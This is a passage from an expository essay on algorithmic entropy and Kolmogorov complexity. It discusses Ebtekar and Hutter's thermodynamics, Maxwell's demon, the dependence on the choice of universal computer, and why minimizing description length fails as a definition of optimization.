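where c is a constant that depends on the computer but not on x or M. The right-hand side is the cost of stating a model plus the description length under it, like the 23 and 47 bits in the example with eight states. Up to the constant, K is therefore at least as short as the best message that any such model allows, with the model's own cost included.

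Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, used this idea to define the entropy of a single physical state. They start by dividing the possible positions and speeds of a system's particles into cells, and treat each cell as one state x. The **algorithmic entropy** of x, a quantity that they took from the computer scientist Péter Gács, is

S(x) = K(x) + log2 π(x)

where π(x) is the size of the cell. If all cells have size 1, the entropy is just K(x). A gas with all its particles in one place has low entropy, because a short program can print the same coordinates again and again.

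Order can lower a system's algorithmic entropy. For example, thirty different books on a shelf have 30! possible orders, so specifying one takes up to 107.7 bits. If the shelf has ten red books, then ten green, then ten blue, a description can state this rule and then use 65.4 bits to specify one of the remaining orders. The shelf's algorithmic entropy is then lower, provided the rule takes less than 42 bits to state.

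### Capacity as a fact about one state

In 2025 Daniel C argued that, under algorithmic entropy, the capacity to optimize is an objective property of a single state. His argument concerns Maxwell's demon, which needs free memory to sort a gas. A change in an observer's beliefs about that memory doesn't let the demon sort more molecules. But ordinary entropy depends on a probability distribution, so it would seem to make the demon's remaining capacity depend on those beliefs.

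How much memory the demon can free depends on what the memory contains, not on what an observer believes about it. Suppose the demon has filled a memory of a million bits with the pattern 01 repeated 500,000 times. A short program can print the whole pattern, so the demon can replace the records with that program and free nearly all of its memory. An observer who thinks the contents are random would assign them an entropy of a million bits and wrongly conclude that the demon has no room left. If the contents had no pattern, the demon could free almost nothing without destroying information.

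The complexity of the gas matters in the same way. It is the minimum memory the demon needs to record the gas's arrangement, and also the minimum knowledge it needs to remove the gas's entropy without making new records. Daniel C also explained why beliefs appear to matter. An observer who learns what is in the demon's memory stores that knowledge physically, in a brain or a notebook, and can use it to help clear the memory. This changes what the observer and the demon can do together, but not what the demon can do alone.

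Ebtekar and Hutter give a similar example, in which a robot flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The robot can then do either a full charge's worth of work or none, and the algorithmic entropy of the actual state shows which. The ordinary entropy, averaged over the two results, gives an estimate of about half a charge's worth.

These arguments concern how much optimization a system could carry out, but not in which direction. For example, a demon with 40 free bits can use them to gather molecules on the left or on the right.

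### The choice of computer

K depends on the choice of universal computer. Switching computers changes every complexity by at most the length of an interpreter between them. Ebtekar and Hutter's deliberately pessimistic estimate of this length is 12 gibibytes, or about 10^11 bits. In physical units that is less than 10^−12 joules per kelvin, which is negligible for a container of gas.

The difference isn't negligible for a building site with four states, where the longest description is only 2 bits longer than the shortest. We can even build a goal into the computer. Given any universal computer, we can make a new one that prints "lumber on the left" when it runs the program 0. If a program starts with 1, the new computer runs the rest of it as the old computer would. The new computer is still universal, but its shortest program prints "lumber on the left". So when descriptions differ by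 only a few bits, choosing the computer raises the same problem as choosing M2.

Ebtekar and Hutter suggest that a realistic computer has a small control unit with no room for arbitrary data, so the laws of nature may determine which strings are simple. They had not yet made this argument rigorous. Their definition also requires dividing the system into cells so that the probabilities of later cells depend only on the present cell. It is still an open problem which divisions have this property, even approximately.

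### What nobody can compute

No program can calculate K(x) for every x. We can find upper limits by running all short programs for longer and longer and noting which ones print x, but a still shorter program might print x later. We cannot prove large lower limits for individual strings, a result known as Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. If we could prove that some string had a complexity of more than a million bits, a short program could search for such a proof and print the string. The string would then have a short program, which contradicts the proof.

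Under a version of Wentworth's definition based on K, to prove that a process has shortened a state's description, we need a lower limit on the old state's K that exceeds an upper limit on the new state's. The theorem rules out proving such a lower limit when the old state is complex.

We can partly get around this by using probability. If the old state came from a million fair coin flips, the chance that its complexity is below about 999,990 bits is less than 1 in 1,024. But this reasoning assumes a distribution for the old state, which the universal code was supposed to make unnecessary.

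Ebtekar and Hutter argue that physics needs an uncomputable entropy. If a short program could find and print a state with provably high entropy, one could use the same program to erase a copy of that state reversibly. The entropy would then drop by a large amount with nothing to balance it, so no computable substitute with large lower bounds could obey the second law. This is a good reason to use K in thermodynamics, but it doesn't help anyone check whether a particular change was an improvement.

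### Simple states and wanted states

Even if we could compute K on an agreed computer, a simple state may not be one anybody wants. A disk full of family photographs might take billions of bits to describe, while a short program can describe the same disk filled with zeros. An optimizer that minimized Kolmogorov complexity would wipe the disk, and it would choose an empty plot over a house.

Speeding up the program on the busy server is a milder case of an improvement that makes a state more complex. The reader who raised this example thought Wentworth's definition could handle it by giving undesirable states extra-long codewords, even when they are simpler than the desirable ones. Wentworth would instead describe only the target, such as the running time.

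Neither answer works with a universal code. The computer has already fixed the codewords, so nobody can lengthen those of undesirable states. Describing only the running time doesn't help either. Suppose a program used to take exactly 2^40 nanoseconds, about 18 minutes, and now takes 601,384,772,913 nanoseconds, about 10 minutes. A very short program can print the old time because it is a power of two, but the new time has no obvious pattern and probably needs about 40 bits. Making the program faster has therefore probably made the description of its running time longer.

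Bringing the goal back as extra information doesn't stop a universal code from giving short descriptions to states the owner doesn't want. Ebtekar and Hutter also define K(x | z), the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer already has z. If z is the architect's plan, a house that follows the plan has a short description. But the empty plot does too, because a program can ignore the plan, so having it available never lengthens a description by more than a constant. The owner needs a code that gives long codewords to the empty plot and every other simple state she doesn't want, and a universal code gives them short ones.
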